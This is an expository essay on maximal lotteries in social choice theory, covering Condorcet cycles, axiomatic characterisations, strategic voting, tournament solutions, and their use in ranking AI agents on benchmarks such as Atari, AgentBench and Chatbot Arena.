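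This mixture ties with A in the sense that, if a proposal is drawn with these probabilities, a random delegate is as likely to prefer it to A as to prefer A to it. The drawn proposal is A itself with probability 1/6, the delegate prefers it to A with probability 5/12, and she prefers A with probability 5/12.

The Borda score leads to a different result. The rows of the table add up to 110 for A, −40 for B, 80 for C and −150 for D, so A wins, although 55 of the 100 delegates prefer C to A. A leads because it beats B by 40, while C loses to B by 10. If the party behind B withdraws its proposal, A's total falls to 70 and C's rises to 90. The assembly then switches from A to C, which violates contraction consistency because A is still available and no delegate has changed her mind. Keeping the scores from the original menu would avoid the switch, but the choice between A and C would then depend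 on what delegates think of a proposal they can no longer adopt.

The maximal lottery also moves to C if B withdraws, but that change is unavoidable because the old mixture included B. If D withdraws instead, the lottery stays the same.

### Transitive members, intransitive group

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and the phenomenon is now called Condorcet's paradox. In the smallest example, three voters rank three options in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Option a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third.

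The paradox is less puzzling because the three majorities are made up of different, overlapping groups of delegates. The 25 delegates who rank A first prefer A to B and B to C. The 45 who rank C first prefer C to A and A to B. The 10 who rank D first prefer B to C and C to A, and the remaining 20 belong only to the majority for B over C. No delegate belongs to all three majorities, since that would require a cyclic preference. The majorities can therefore add up to at most 200 per cent of the delegates, and here they add up to 70 + 55 + 55 = 180 per cent. The same limit applies to a person whose ranking is transitive on every occasion but changes between occasions.

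Longer cycles allow larger majorities. If 100 voters rank 100 options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, then whichever option wins, 99 of them prefer the one just before it in that order.

Groups of transitive voters can produce any pattern of majorities, not only simple cycles. McGarvey published this theorem in 1953, and *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) uses it. Two voters are enough to make x beat y. The first ranks x first, y second and then the other options in some order. The second ranks those other options in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two voters agree that x is better than y and cancel out on every other pair of options. Enough such pairs of voters can produce a table with any even margins. So an assembly whose members are all transitive can have practically any comparison function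 that SSB utility allows.

### Why add up the margins?

φ describes how one person already chooses, but an assembly's φ has to be constructed from its members' rankings, and somebody has to decide how. Some work on maximal lotteries uses only the direction of each majority and ignores its margin, which would give A, B and C one third of the budget each. Cubing the margins would instead give C 32/33. Two sets of axioms single out the margins themselves, without any transformation.

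The first comes from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow required a group's preferences to satisfy two conditions. Pareto optimality means that if nobody prefers y to x and somebody prefers x to y, the group prefers x. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the group's preferences among some options depend only on the members' preferences among those options. He proved that if the group's preferences must also be transitive, a single member dictates them.

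Brandl and Brandt keep both conditions but replace transitivity with the axioms of SSB utility, and they require the group to treat all members alike. If there are at least five options and members may hold a wide enough range of preferences, only one rule meets these requirements. Under this rule, each member contributes +1 to φ(x, y) if she prefers x, −1 if she prefers y and 0 if she is indifferent, and the group adds up these numbers. Arrow had suggested in 1951 that a concept of rationality that accounts for probability mixtures might resolve the paradox.

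Arrow's independence condition prevents the rule from taking into account how strongly each member feels. Suppose that two people rate three options from 0 to 1. The first person rates them 1, 0 and 0, and the second rates them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by a total of 4/3 to 1. If the first person instead rates the second option 1/2, its total rises to 3/2 and it wins, although both people still rank the first two options as before. The higher rating affects only how she compares the second option with gambles that involve the third, and the group is not supposed to use that comparison when choosing between the first two.

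The other set of axioms comes from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. They consider rules that turn rankings into lotteries and impose two main conditions:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of voters choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding close variants of one option does not change the probability of any other option, and the variants share their probability as they would if they were the only options.

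The maximal lottery satisfies the first because the margins of the combined group are a weighted average of those of the two groups. If φ(p, q) is at least 0 in both, it is at least 0 in the average. Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule satisfies both conditions, and that the maximal lottery is the only randomised rule that does. (They assume that the rule responds continuously to the rankings, almost always gives a single lottery, and lets a lone voter have the better of two options.)

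A small example shows why randomising helps. Suppose nine voters form a cycle, three with each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. A deterministic rule has to pick one of the three options, and since their positions are symmetric, we can call it a. Five other voters all put b last, and three of them prefer a to c, so a is their Condorcet winner. Both groups therefore choose a, but if all fourteen vote together, c beats both a and b by eight to six. A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must now choose c, so it violates population-consistency. The maximal lottery avoids this conflict because the nine voters choose equal thirds and the five choose a for certain. Since the two groups choose differently, the condition does not require anything of the combined vote.

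This conflict goes back to a dispute between Condorcet and Borda, whose rule satisfies population-consistency but can reject a Condorcet winner. *Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) links population-consistency to participation, the principle that voting should never give a voter a worse result than abstaining. The maximal lottery also satisfies participation, if voters compare lotteries by how often each gives the better option. Let p be the maximal lottery without a particular voter and q the maximal lottery with her. Among the other voters, the margin of q over p is at most 0, because p is maximal for them. Among all voters, it is at least 0, because q is maximal for everyone together. Her own contribution must therefore be at least 0, so she does not prefer p to q.

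### A contest between voting rules

Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, give the game a more literal second player, a rival voting rule. Two rules receive the same ballots and each picks a winner. Each rule scores one point for every voter who prefers its winner to the other's, and the rule with the higher average score is better. The margins are the payoffs of this game, so a rule that draws its winner from the maximal lottery never loses on average. Whenever there is a cycle, every deterministic rule has a rival that beats it. If the assembly adopts the proposal with the most first places, it picks C, and a rule that picks B wins by 55 to 45.

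Rivest and Shen also simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters. They placed everyone at random on a sphere and had voters rank the candidates by distance. The maximal lottery's winner beat the plurality winner by an average of 3 votes per election, the instant-runoff winner by 1.4, and the Borda winner by 0.25. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. The lottery's advantage over two deterministic rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one was less than 0.02 votes.

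They also tested a deterministic variant, which always elects the candidate with the highest probability in the lottery. It finished a thousandth of a vote ahead of the lottery. That must be luck, because every option in the support of a maximal lottery ties with the lottery. So the practical case for randomising is weak against the rival rules people actually use, but stronger if someone can predict the assembly's choice and propose the one option that beats it.

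The political scientist William Riker objected that a randomised outcome depends on something other than the voters' will. Rivest and Shen reply that randomising lets a rule follow the voters' will more closely. By their measure it does, because for any fixed choice from a cycle there is another option that more voters prefer.

### What the margins leave out

The budget reading requires an assumption that is much more natural for lotteries. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D has to be indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D, because she prefers A to C and C to D. In a lottery, the mixture gives her either A or D, but in a budget it gives education and the military 25 per cent each, transport 30 and health 20. C gives health 30 per cent and education and the military 20 each. A delegate who cares about hospitals has no reason to be indifferent between the two budgets.

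Brandl and Brandt accept that the theory leaves out interdependent departments and diminishing returns to spending. They also do not address how the four proposals are selected for consideration. The mixture would be easier to defend if the assembly were dividing time, with each proposal in force for its share of the years.

The margins also don't measure how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, imagines a club of 101 people choosing one form of entertainment for everyone. Fifty are football fanatics, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy. The football fans find the musical almost as bad as the ballet, and the ballet fans find it almost as bad as the football. The musical still beats each of the others by 51 to 50, so the maximal lottery assigns it probability 1, although 100 of the 101 members would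 rather toss a coin between football and ballet. The margins would be the same if those 100 members thought the musical nearly as good as their favourite.

The rule is also strictly majoritarian. If the only options are C and A and 51 of 100 delegates prefer C, C gets the whole budget. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter and adopts her first choice, would in effect give C 51 per cent and A 49 per cent. A permanent majority could use the maximal lottery to exclude everyone else from the budget, which is a serious drawback for an assembly that meets every year.

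### Gaining by misreporting

Voters can also manipulate the rule. Suppose that the 20 delegates who rank the proposals B, A, C, D report B, C, A, D instead. The margin of C over A rises from 10 to 50, and the other margins in the cycle stay the same. Since B's weight is proportional to C's margin over A, the weights change from 10, 10 and 40 to 10, 50 and 40:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
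| 20 delegates misreport | 1/10 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

The new lottery is better for these delegates however strongly they feel. It raises the probability of getting their favourite, B, from 1/6 to 1/2, and of getting one of their top two from 1/3 to 3/5.

Extra support can also harm a proposal through the same effect. If these 20 delegates sincerely came to rank the proposals A, B, C, D, A's margin over B would rise to 80. The weights would then be 10, 10 and 80, so A's share would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. Rivest and Shen acknowledge both problems. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a randomised rule must be a random dictatorship if it never rewards lying and never selects an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. Nearly every other rule can be manipulated, as maximal lotteries can, but under many common rules, including Borda's, ranking a proposal higher never reduces its chances.

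Brandl and colleagues cite a result that nobody can manipulate the rule when there is a strict Condorcet winner. This is reassuring only if voters care solely about how often they get the better option. In the 101 Club, suppose the musical lover prefers football to ballet, and one football fan falsely ranks ballet above the musical. Ballet now beats the musical, the musical beats football, and football beats ballet, each by 51 to 50, so the club draws one of the three with equal probability. The football fan now has a one in three chance of football instead of a guaranteed musical. Since she thinks the musical is nearly as bad as the ballet, she is much better off.

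### How often chance is needed

If the options can't be divided, the outcome of a cycle is random. Brandl and colleagues expect many people to regard a presidential election settled by lottery as a failure of democracy, but they think coworkers could happily use a lottery to choose where to have lunch each day. Some towns already break exact ties by chance. Rivest and Shen mention Cave Creek, Arizona, where two council candidates drew cards in 2009.

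The rule randomises only when there is no strict Condorcet winner, which seems to be uncommon in political elections. Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox may occur but is probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations by Brandl and colleagues, with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their positions in a space of opinions, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with 50. An assembly with dozens of possible budgets should therefore expect cycles more often than an electorate with three candidates.

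The lottery usually includes only a few options, though. In simulations with up to 30 options, it included fewer than four on average. It can include many more in unusual elections, but Charikar and colleagues prove that a short list is always enough for an approximation. For any ε > 0, there is a list of about π/(8ε²) options, possibly with repeats, such that on average at most a fraction ½ + ε of voters prefer any given option to a random member of the list. The list has about 39 entries for ε = 0.1 and about 157 for ε = 0.05, regardless of how many options and voters there are.

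One makes the list by drawing options repeatedly from a maximal lottery. This method also works for other zero-sum games, but there the list's length must grow with the logarithm of the number of options. Elections do not need the longer list because each voter ranks all the options in a single order. For any one voter, the share of the list ranked below a given option is close to the probability that a single draw from the lottery ranks below it. This holds for all options at once, with an error that depends only on the length of the list. Averaging over voters does not increase the error.

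The approximation matters because a list may have to be arbitrarily long to avoid every defeat. An election can have so many options that, for any list of 157 of them, some outside option beats every member by a slim majority.

### When the majority votes on the lotteries

Two options can tie in expected margin even when one would win a direct vote. Suppose the assembly votes between the mixture 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C and proposal B, and each delegate prefers whichever is more likely to give her the better proposal. The 45 delegates who rank C first vote for the mixture, and the other 55 vote for B. The mixture ties with B in expected margin only because its supporters each prefer it by 5/6, while 25 of its opponents prefer B by only 1/2.

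Zeckhauser studied the show of hands for voters who compare lotteries by their own expected utilities. His argument, with three options and no ties, is as follows.

1. A lottery over two options loses to one of them. If a majority prefers x to y, the same majority prefers x to any mixture of x and y.
2. A lottery over all three consists of one option and a lottery over the other two. Replacing that inner lottery with whichever of the two options the majority prefers gives a new lottery that the same majority prefers to the original.
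3. So only a single option can be unbeaten, and it has to be a Condorcet winner.
4. Even a Condorcet winner can lose to a lottery, unless it is the first choice of a majority.

The 101 Club illustrates the last step. The coin toss beats the musical by 100 to 1. If the musical lover prefers football to ballet, football beats the coin toss by 51 to 50, and the musical beats football by the same margin. Every option and every lottery loses to some other. Zeckhauser notes that the problem disappears if the fans dislike risk so much that no lottery over football and ballet is better than the musical for both groups at once.

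Under a show of hands, the margin of p over q is the average over voters of sgn[uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)], where uᵢ is voter i's expected utility and sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. This margin is still skew-symmetric, but it is no longer an average of margins between single options, so the minimax theorem does not apply.

When three people divide a dollar by majority vote, the earlier convexity axiom fails. Each person wants as much as possible for herself. Any division gives somebody a positive amount, which the other two can take and share, so every division loses to another by two votes to one. A majority prefers both (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) to equal thirds, but only the second person prefers the average of these two divisions, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), to equal thirds. The divisions that a majority prefers to equal thirds therefore do not form a convex set,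 so Sonnenschein's theorem cannot guarantee an optimum either.

Brandl and colleagues point out that Zeckhauser's difficulty disappears if the group uses expected margins. But the group then gives up the information about preference intensity that made lotteries attractive in the club.

### Lotteries over lotteries

Garrabrant proposes to keep that information by adding another level of chance. A lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. To compare two lottery-lotteries, we draw one lottery from each and let a random voter choose between them by expected utility. The first lottery-lottery is at least as good as the second if the voter is at least as likely to prefer the lottery drawn from the first as the one drawn from the second. The proposal amounts to treating every lottery as an option and finding a maximal lottery over these options.

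For example, suppose three people have to choose a leader. Each values leading at 1, having someone else lead at 0, and having no leader at some e between 0 and 1/3. Two of the three prefer having no leader to any particular leader, so having no leader is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery puts all its probability on it. Yet all three would be better off drawing the leader at random, which has an expected value of 1/3 for each.

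A lottery over the three leaders is equivalent to a division of a dollar, so if the group settles on equal chances, two members can outvote the third. The group can instead draw the chances themselves at random, so that they always add up to 1 and each person's chance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3. If a rival lottery gives the three people chances x₁, x₂ and x₃, person i prefers it with probability at most 3xᵢ/2, so on average at most 3/2 of the three people prefer it. Having no leader does worse as a rival, because on average only 9e/2 people prefer it, which is less than 3/2. This lottery-lottery therefore never loses, and each person ends up leading with probability 1/3.

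No one knows whether such a solution exists for every group. *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, conjectures that it does. The post proves the result for any finite set of lotteries, because the minimax theorem then applies. A group could therefore use the method today by allowing only whole-percentage probabilities.

The proof does not extend to all lotteries, because a game with infinitely many options need not have an equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger wins, then however one player chooses, the other can usually win by naming a large enough number. An equilibrium would exist if the payoffs were continuous, because the set of lotteries is closed and bounded. But when a voter is indifferent between two lotteries, a slight change in either can swing her whole vote, so the payoffs jump. The post compares the problem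 to Colonel Blotto, a game in which two officers divide their troops between battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Each voter corresponds to a battlefield, and her expected utility to the troops sent there.

The evidence for the conjecture is encouraging but thin. For one group of three voters and three candidates, the post reports the solution calculated on two grids of different fineness. The candidates' overall chances were about 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 on one grid and 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320 on the other, which suggests that they converge. One reader of the post tried to prove the general case but withdrew his proof after finding counterexamples to a step in it. Another proved that a solution exists under a weaker definition, but that definition would allow a rule that fails to choose a unanimous favourite half the time.

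The original conjecture remains open, although the title of a later post, *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, might suggest otherwise. The post proves existence for a different comparison, which ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. This mean assigns each lottery a single number that varies continuously with the lottery, so a maximum was certain to exist.

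Maximising the geometric mean selects the same outcome as John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, but it departs from majority rule. If 51 of 100 voters care only about C and 49 only about A, C gets a probability of 51 per cent, whereas majority rule would give it 100 per cent. In the 101 Club, if each member cares only about her own favourite, football and ballet get probabilities of 50/101 each and the musical gets 1/101. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions*, an older paper that follows up Zeckhauser's, recommends maximising the product of utilities because this gives minorities more influence than majority voting does.

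## Ranking competitors from head-to-head results

A round-robin tournament, in which every player meets every other once, produces the same kind of table as a vote. If there are no draws and only wins and losses count, every margin is 1 or −1. Suppose five players get these results:

| Player | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, e | c, d |
| b | c, d, e | a |
| c | a, d | b, e |
| d | a, e | b, c |
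| e | c | a, b, d |

Player b has the most wins but lost to a, so nobody beat everyone. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. These three form a cycle, and d and e each lose to two of them, so the lottery beats both d and e by 1/3.

### Three sets of winners

The support of the maximal lottery in a tournament is called the bipartisan set, a name Brandt credits to the economist Roger Myerson. Two other well-known ways to choose the best players don't use probabilities.

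The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Here it contains all five players, because e beats c, c beats a, a beats b, b beats d and d beats e. This method therefore counts e among the best players even though e has only one win.

The uncovered set is stricter. One player covers another if she beats him and also beats everyone he beats. Player b covers e because b beats e and also beats c, the only player e beats. No player covers a, b, c or d, so these four form the uncovered set.

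The bipartisan set always lies inside the uncovered set. To see why, suppose x covers y and a maximal lottery gives y positive probability. Then y ties with the lottery. But x does at least as well as y against every opponent, and strictly better against y itself, so x would beat the lottery, which is impossible. The uncovered set lies inside the top cycle, because every member of the top cycle covers every outsider.

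Only the bipartisan set excludes d, who has as many wins as a and c. Someone who has to name a single champion may find this arbitrary. The argument for excluding d is that a rival who picks a, b or c at random beats d two times in three, and no player or lottery has an advantage over that rival.

### Why a tournament has only one maximal lottery

Brandt reports that Fisher and Ryan (1992) and Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) independently proved that a tournament has exactly one maximal lottery. One can prove this just by considering which numbers are odd and which are even.

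1. Suppose there were two maximal lotteries, p and q. Let S be the players to whom at least one of them gives positive probability. Both lotteries tie with everyone in S, by the averaging argument that shows a maximal lottery ties with its own support.
2. Let t(y) = p(y) − q(y). Then Σᵧ φ(x, y) t(y) = 0 for every x in S, and the numbers t(y) add up to 0.
3. All the coefficients in these equations are whole numbers. If the equations have a solution other than zero, they therefore have one in whole numbers, and by halving it as often as necessary we can ensure that at least one number is odd.
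4. Changing a plus to a minus never changes whether a sum is even. Since φ(x, y) is 1 or −1 for every y except x, the sum of all the t(y) apart from t(x) must be even. The sum including t(x) is 0, so t(x) is even too. This holds for every x in S, which contradicts step 3.

The argument works whenever the margins are odd, and Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton extended the theorem to this case in 1997. So an assembly with an odd number of members has exactly one maximal lottery if every member ranks the options without ties.

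Knowing the margins usually changes the lottery. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat an older program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent of games. If only the direction of each result counts, each program gets a probability of 1/3. The margins are 0.4, 1 and 0.2, so the rule for three-option cycles gives the value version 5/8, Zen 1/4 and the policy version 1/8. Elo ratings put the policy version first and wrongly predict that it beats the value version 59 per cent of the time.

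Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explains why half the options are in the support on average when the margins are random. For an odd number of options n, there are always weights, some perhaps negative, with which every option ties. The maximal lottery uses every option if all these weights have the same sign. Reversing every result between one group of options and the rest flips the signs of that group's weights, and the reversed table is just as likely as the original. All 2ⁿ sign patterns are therefore equally likely. Two of them, all plus and all minus, give a lottery that uses every option, so this happens with probability 2/2ⁿ. Every other support with an odd number of options has the same probability, and each option belongs to half of these supports.

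### A second copy of rock

Now suppose someone enters a second copy of rock in rock-paper-scissors:

| φ(row, column) | Rock 1 | Rock 2 | Paper | Scissors | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Before the second rock was added, every total was 0. Paper now leads because it beats both rocks, and scissors comes last because it loses to both, although neither paper nor scissors has got better or worse. The Borda score gives every entrant equal weight, so it measures success against an opponent who plays rock half the time.

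In the maximal lottery, paper and scissors still get 1/3 each, and the two rocks share the remaining 1/3. The lottery's margin against any option depends on the rocks' total probability but not on how they divide it, so the conditions for never losing are the same as before and allow any division. The uniqueness theorem does not apply because it requires odd margins, and the two rocks tie with a margin of 0.

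A linear program solver might give the whole third to one rock and nothing to the other, which would make one of two identical entrants look essential and the other useless. Balduzzi and colleagues break the tie by choosing the most even lottery (the one with the greatest entropy), which gives each rock 1/6.

This tie-break can bring back the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose a and b tie, a beats c by 0.2, and b beats c by 0.8. Every mixture of a and b is maximal, and the most even one gives each 1/2, so c loses to it by 0.5. If someone adds a copy of a, the most even lottery gives the two copies and b 1/3 each, and c now loses by only 0.4. Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies do not affect their method, but this holds only if all ties come from copies.

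Adding copies of an agent to the pool can distort Elo ratings considerably. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, consider three agents where A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63 per cent of the time.

### Nash averaging

This is a practical problem for developers of AI systems, who often add slightly different versions of the same program or several tests of the same skill. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a solution in 2018. When programs play each other, the method uses the log odds of winning as margins, finds the most even maximal lottery, and scores each program by its average margin against that lottery. Programs in the lottery's support score 0, the highest possible score.

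When programs face tasks instead of each other, one player picks a program and the other picks a task. The first player receives the program's score on that task, and the second tries to keep the score low. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. They rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 to 1. The human tied for first place with the best programs of the time, though the programs had seemed better than humans on average. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs.

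That may be right, but a tie for first place is weak evidence for it, because every agent in an equilibrium's support gets the same score. Suppose program X scores 1 on 53 games and 0 on the last, while program Y scores 0 on those 53 and 1 on the last. In equilibrium, the second player picks the last game half the time and one of the others half the time, so X and Y tie at 1/2.

The complaint that minimax play is too pessimistic is reasonable here, because the second player is an adversary who looks for each program's weaknesses rather than just a stand-in for the menu. People who use the programs don't necessarily behave like that.

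### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues avoid the adversary by treating each task as a voter that ranks the programs by their scores. The margin of x over y is the number of tasks on which x does better minus the number on which y does better. They call this Voting-as-Evaluation, compare nine voting rules, and favour maximal lotteries. The second player again picks a rival program, and X beats Y by 53 tasks to 1.

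They tested both methods on Atari results and on AgentBench, a benchmark where language models carry out tasks such as browsing the web and querying databases:

| Data | Maximal lottery | Nash averaging | Tasks with weight in Nash averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 programs, 54 Atari games | Rainbow | Rainbow, A3C, Distributional DQN and Dueling DQN tie | 4 of 54 |
| The same, plus a human and a random player | Rainbow | Rainbow, A3C, Distributional DQN and the human tie | 4 of 54 |
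| 25 language models, 8 tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tie | 2 of 8 |

On AgentBench, Nash averaging gives 86.5 per cent of the weight to online shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. On Atari, it gave weight to four games when comparing the eight programs, but only one of those games still had any after the two new players joined. Nash averaging also depends on how one rescales the scores. Without rescaling, a skiing game would get all the weight, because every program scores below −10,000 on it. Voting needs no rescaling, but it ignores the margin by which a program wins a task.

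Rainbow and GPT-4 are Condorcet winners, so in each case the maximal lottery puts all its probability on the winner. If the margins were random, a Condorcet winner would exist among 8 programs only one time in 16, and among 25 programs less than once in 600,000. Real programs differ in overall quality, so half the field is far too high an estimate of how many programs the lottery gives positive probability here.

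Lanctot and colleagues also used about 28,000 online games to rank human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and then predicted the results of 3,000 other games. Some voting rules predicted these results better than Elo did. They did not test maximal lotteries, which would have needed a table of about 2.8 billion margins for the 52,958 players, so the result is not evidence for that rule.

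The two methods also disagree about copies of tasks, though both ignore a second copy of a program. If someone adds 53 copies of the one game that suits Y, Y wins the vote by 54 to 53, while Nash averaging still reports a tie. Balduzzi and colleagues want copied tasks to make no difference. Lanctot and colleagues object that an evaluator could then no longer give important tasks more weight. The right treatment depends on whether a skill appears in many tests because users need it often or because such tests are easy to write, and evaluators cannot tell which from the scores.

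### Language models and their prompts

Public leaderboards for language models have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt and choose between two models' answers, and these choices determine each model's Elo score. Anyone can submit similar prompts as often as they like.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) adds a third player to the game. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a prompt player picks a prompt. The king's payoff ranges from −1 to 1, depending on which model's answer a judge prefers. The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff, except that picking the same model as the king always gives the rebel −1. The prompt player does well when the judge clearly prefers either answer, so prompts that separate strong models get the most weight.

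This game is not zero-sum and may have many equilibria that lead to different rankings. To select one, Liu and colleagues start from an even mixture and follow a path of approximate equilibria to an exact one. With ordinary entropy, the starting point would depend on the number of copies of each action, so they use "affinity entropy" instead, which treats identical actions as one. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching to it. At an equilibrium, this gain is never positive.

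Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Before the additions, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking. With 250 extra prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 extra. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the equilibrium ranking was no longer stable.

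Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first but was also the judge, so its first place means little, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as objective. The comparison before and after the additions does not depend on a fair judge. But Liu and colleagues designed the method to ignore exact copies, and an attacker would probably reword the prompts. They give no guarantee for near copies, although they report that the ranking changes only gradually as such prompts accumulate.

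They also simulated developers who keep releasing whichever new model would get the highest rating. Developers who pursued Elo ratings specialised in the skill most common among the prompts, while those who pursued equilibrium ratings improved a wider range of skills.

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid having to choose one equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices and none would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Among these, they minimise the largest gain that any action would offer a player who switched to it, fix the ratings of the actions that reach this limit, and repeat for the rest. Each step is a linear program. Several equilibria may remain, but they all give the same ratings. They prove that adding copies of an action does not affect the ratings in games with any number of players.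 They also note that there is no general measure of how good a rating method is, so the case for theirs rests on properties like this one.

### Ranking everyone else

A maximal lottery is an unbeaten mixture of players, but a league table also has to rank the players outside it. Nash averaging ranks them by their margins against the lottery. Lanctot and colleagues instead remove the winners, find the maximal lottery among the remaining players, and repeat until none are left. In the five-player tournament, d and e both lose to the lottery by 1/3, so Nash averaging ties them. Under the removal method, d takes the next place because it beats e after a, b and c are removed.

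The two methods can also give opposite orders. Suppose a beats b by 1.6 and c by 0.2, and b beats c by 1.6. Ranking by margins against the winner puts c second, because c lost to a by less than b did. Removing the winner and ranking again puts b second, because b beats c. The first method suits someone who wants to know who could challenge the winner, and the second suits someone who needs a replacement.

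On AgentBench, the removal method produced a clear order for the first six models, each of which was a Condorcet winner among those left. The next round gave one model a probability of 0.56 and another 0.43, and Lanctot and colleagues ranked them in that order. That ranking is hard to justify, because a larger share of the lottery does not mean a better player. In the Go example, Zen's share is twice that of the policy version, even though the policy version beat Zen in every game.

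### One result can change the winners

If b had lost to d in the tournament above, the cycle would be d, b and c, and these three would get 1/3 each. Player a would drop from 1/3 to 0 because of a match she did not play in.

Scores based on the lottery can jump as well. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example of a pure cycle with a ranking of strength ε, all three options have a Nash average of 0 until ε reaches 1/2, where the second option's average drops to −1.5. Since evaluators estimate win rates from a limited number of games, they should check before publishing the weights whether plausible errors in those estimates would change the support.

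A player who loses to the lottery can join or leave without changing it, as proposal D could in the assembly. Results between two players with no weight in the lottery don't affect it either.

### Opponents who count for nothing

Beaten players do not affect the maximal lottery, which is a drawback if competitors mostly meet weak opponents. For example, a league might have eleven players, nine of them amateurs. Player x beats every amateur every time. Player y beats each amateur 60 per cent of the time and beats x 51 per cent of the time. The maximal lottery picks y with certainty, since y is more likely than not to beat each of the others. But if everyone plays everyone once, x can expect 9.49 wins and y only 5.91.

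A coach who wants to win this league should hire x. She knows how often each opponent will appear, so she can choose the player with the best average margin against that mixture and does not need an equilibrium. A coach preparing for a single match against an opponent who will see her choice should hire y. Balduzzi and colleagues consider it a strength that easy tasks and poor agents do not affect their results, but concede that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

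Voting-as-Evaluation restores part of that control by letting an evaluator weight the tasks by how often users need them. The maximal lottery still compares the programs, so common tasks count for more without copies of a program adding weight. Weighting tasks does not help x, because its weak opponents are rival players rather than tasks, and the lottery gives them no weight however many enter.

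## A learner that sees only pairwise comparisons

In an example from Brandt, a company has several advertisements aimed at different groups of users. It shows each visitor to its website two of them and learns only which one, if either, the visitor clicks. The company starts with no information and loses clicks by trying out weak advertisements. It has to choose which ones to show before it has compared most pairs, unlike a tournament organiser, who can wait until everyone has played to work out who did best.

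Suppose there are three advertisements with the margins used earlier: a beats b by 1, b beats c by 1/3, and c beats a by 2/3. The maximal lottery shows a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The company has to find these probabilities without knowing the margins.

### Dueling bandits

Yue and colleagues introduced this setting as the dueling bandit problem in 2009. In a bandit problem, the learner finds out about an option only by trying it. Here the learner picks two options, x and y, in each round, and the result is 1 if x wins and −1 if y wins. The average result over many duels between x and y is φ(x, y). A duel gives no direct information about any other pair.

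*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) adds information about the visitor, such as a search query. Each option is now a policy, a rule that uses this information to pick an advertisement. The margin of one policy over another is the average margin between the advertisements they pick, taken over random visitors. This table of margins is also skew-symmetric, so it has a maximal lottery, which Dudík and colleagues call the von Neumann winner.

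Information about visitors can remove a cycle. Suppose three equally common types of visitor rank the advertisements a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If the company cannot tell the types apart, the maximal lottery shows each advertisement a third of the time. A company that can tell them apart could show each type its favourite. That policy beats any fixed advertisement by a margin of 2/3, and no policy beats it, but the company can adopt it only if it is in the set of policies being considered. Dudík and colleagues consider large sets, such as all decision trees, and think it unrealistic to expect one policy in a large and varied set to beat every other.

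Most earlier algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues checked this assumption on 136 functions for ranking search results, using simulated clicks from users seeking general information about a topic. The chance that a random group of these rankers contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the group grew. But across more than a million tables of margins, no maximal lottery included more than five rankers, fewer than 0.03 per cent included five, and the vast majority included one or three.

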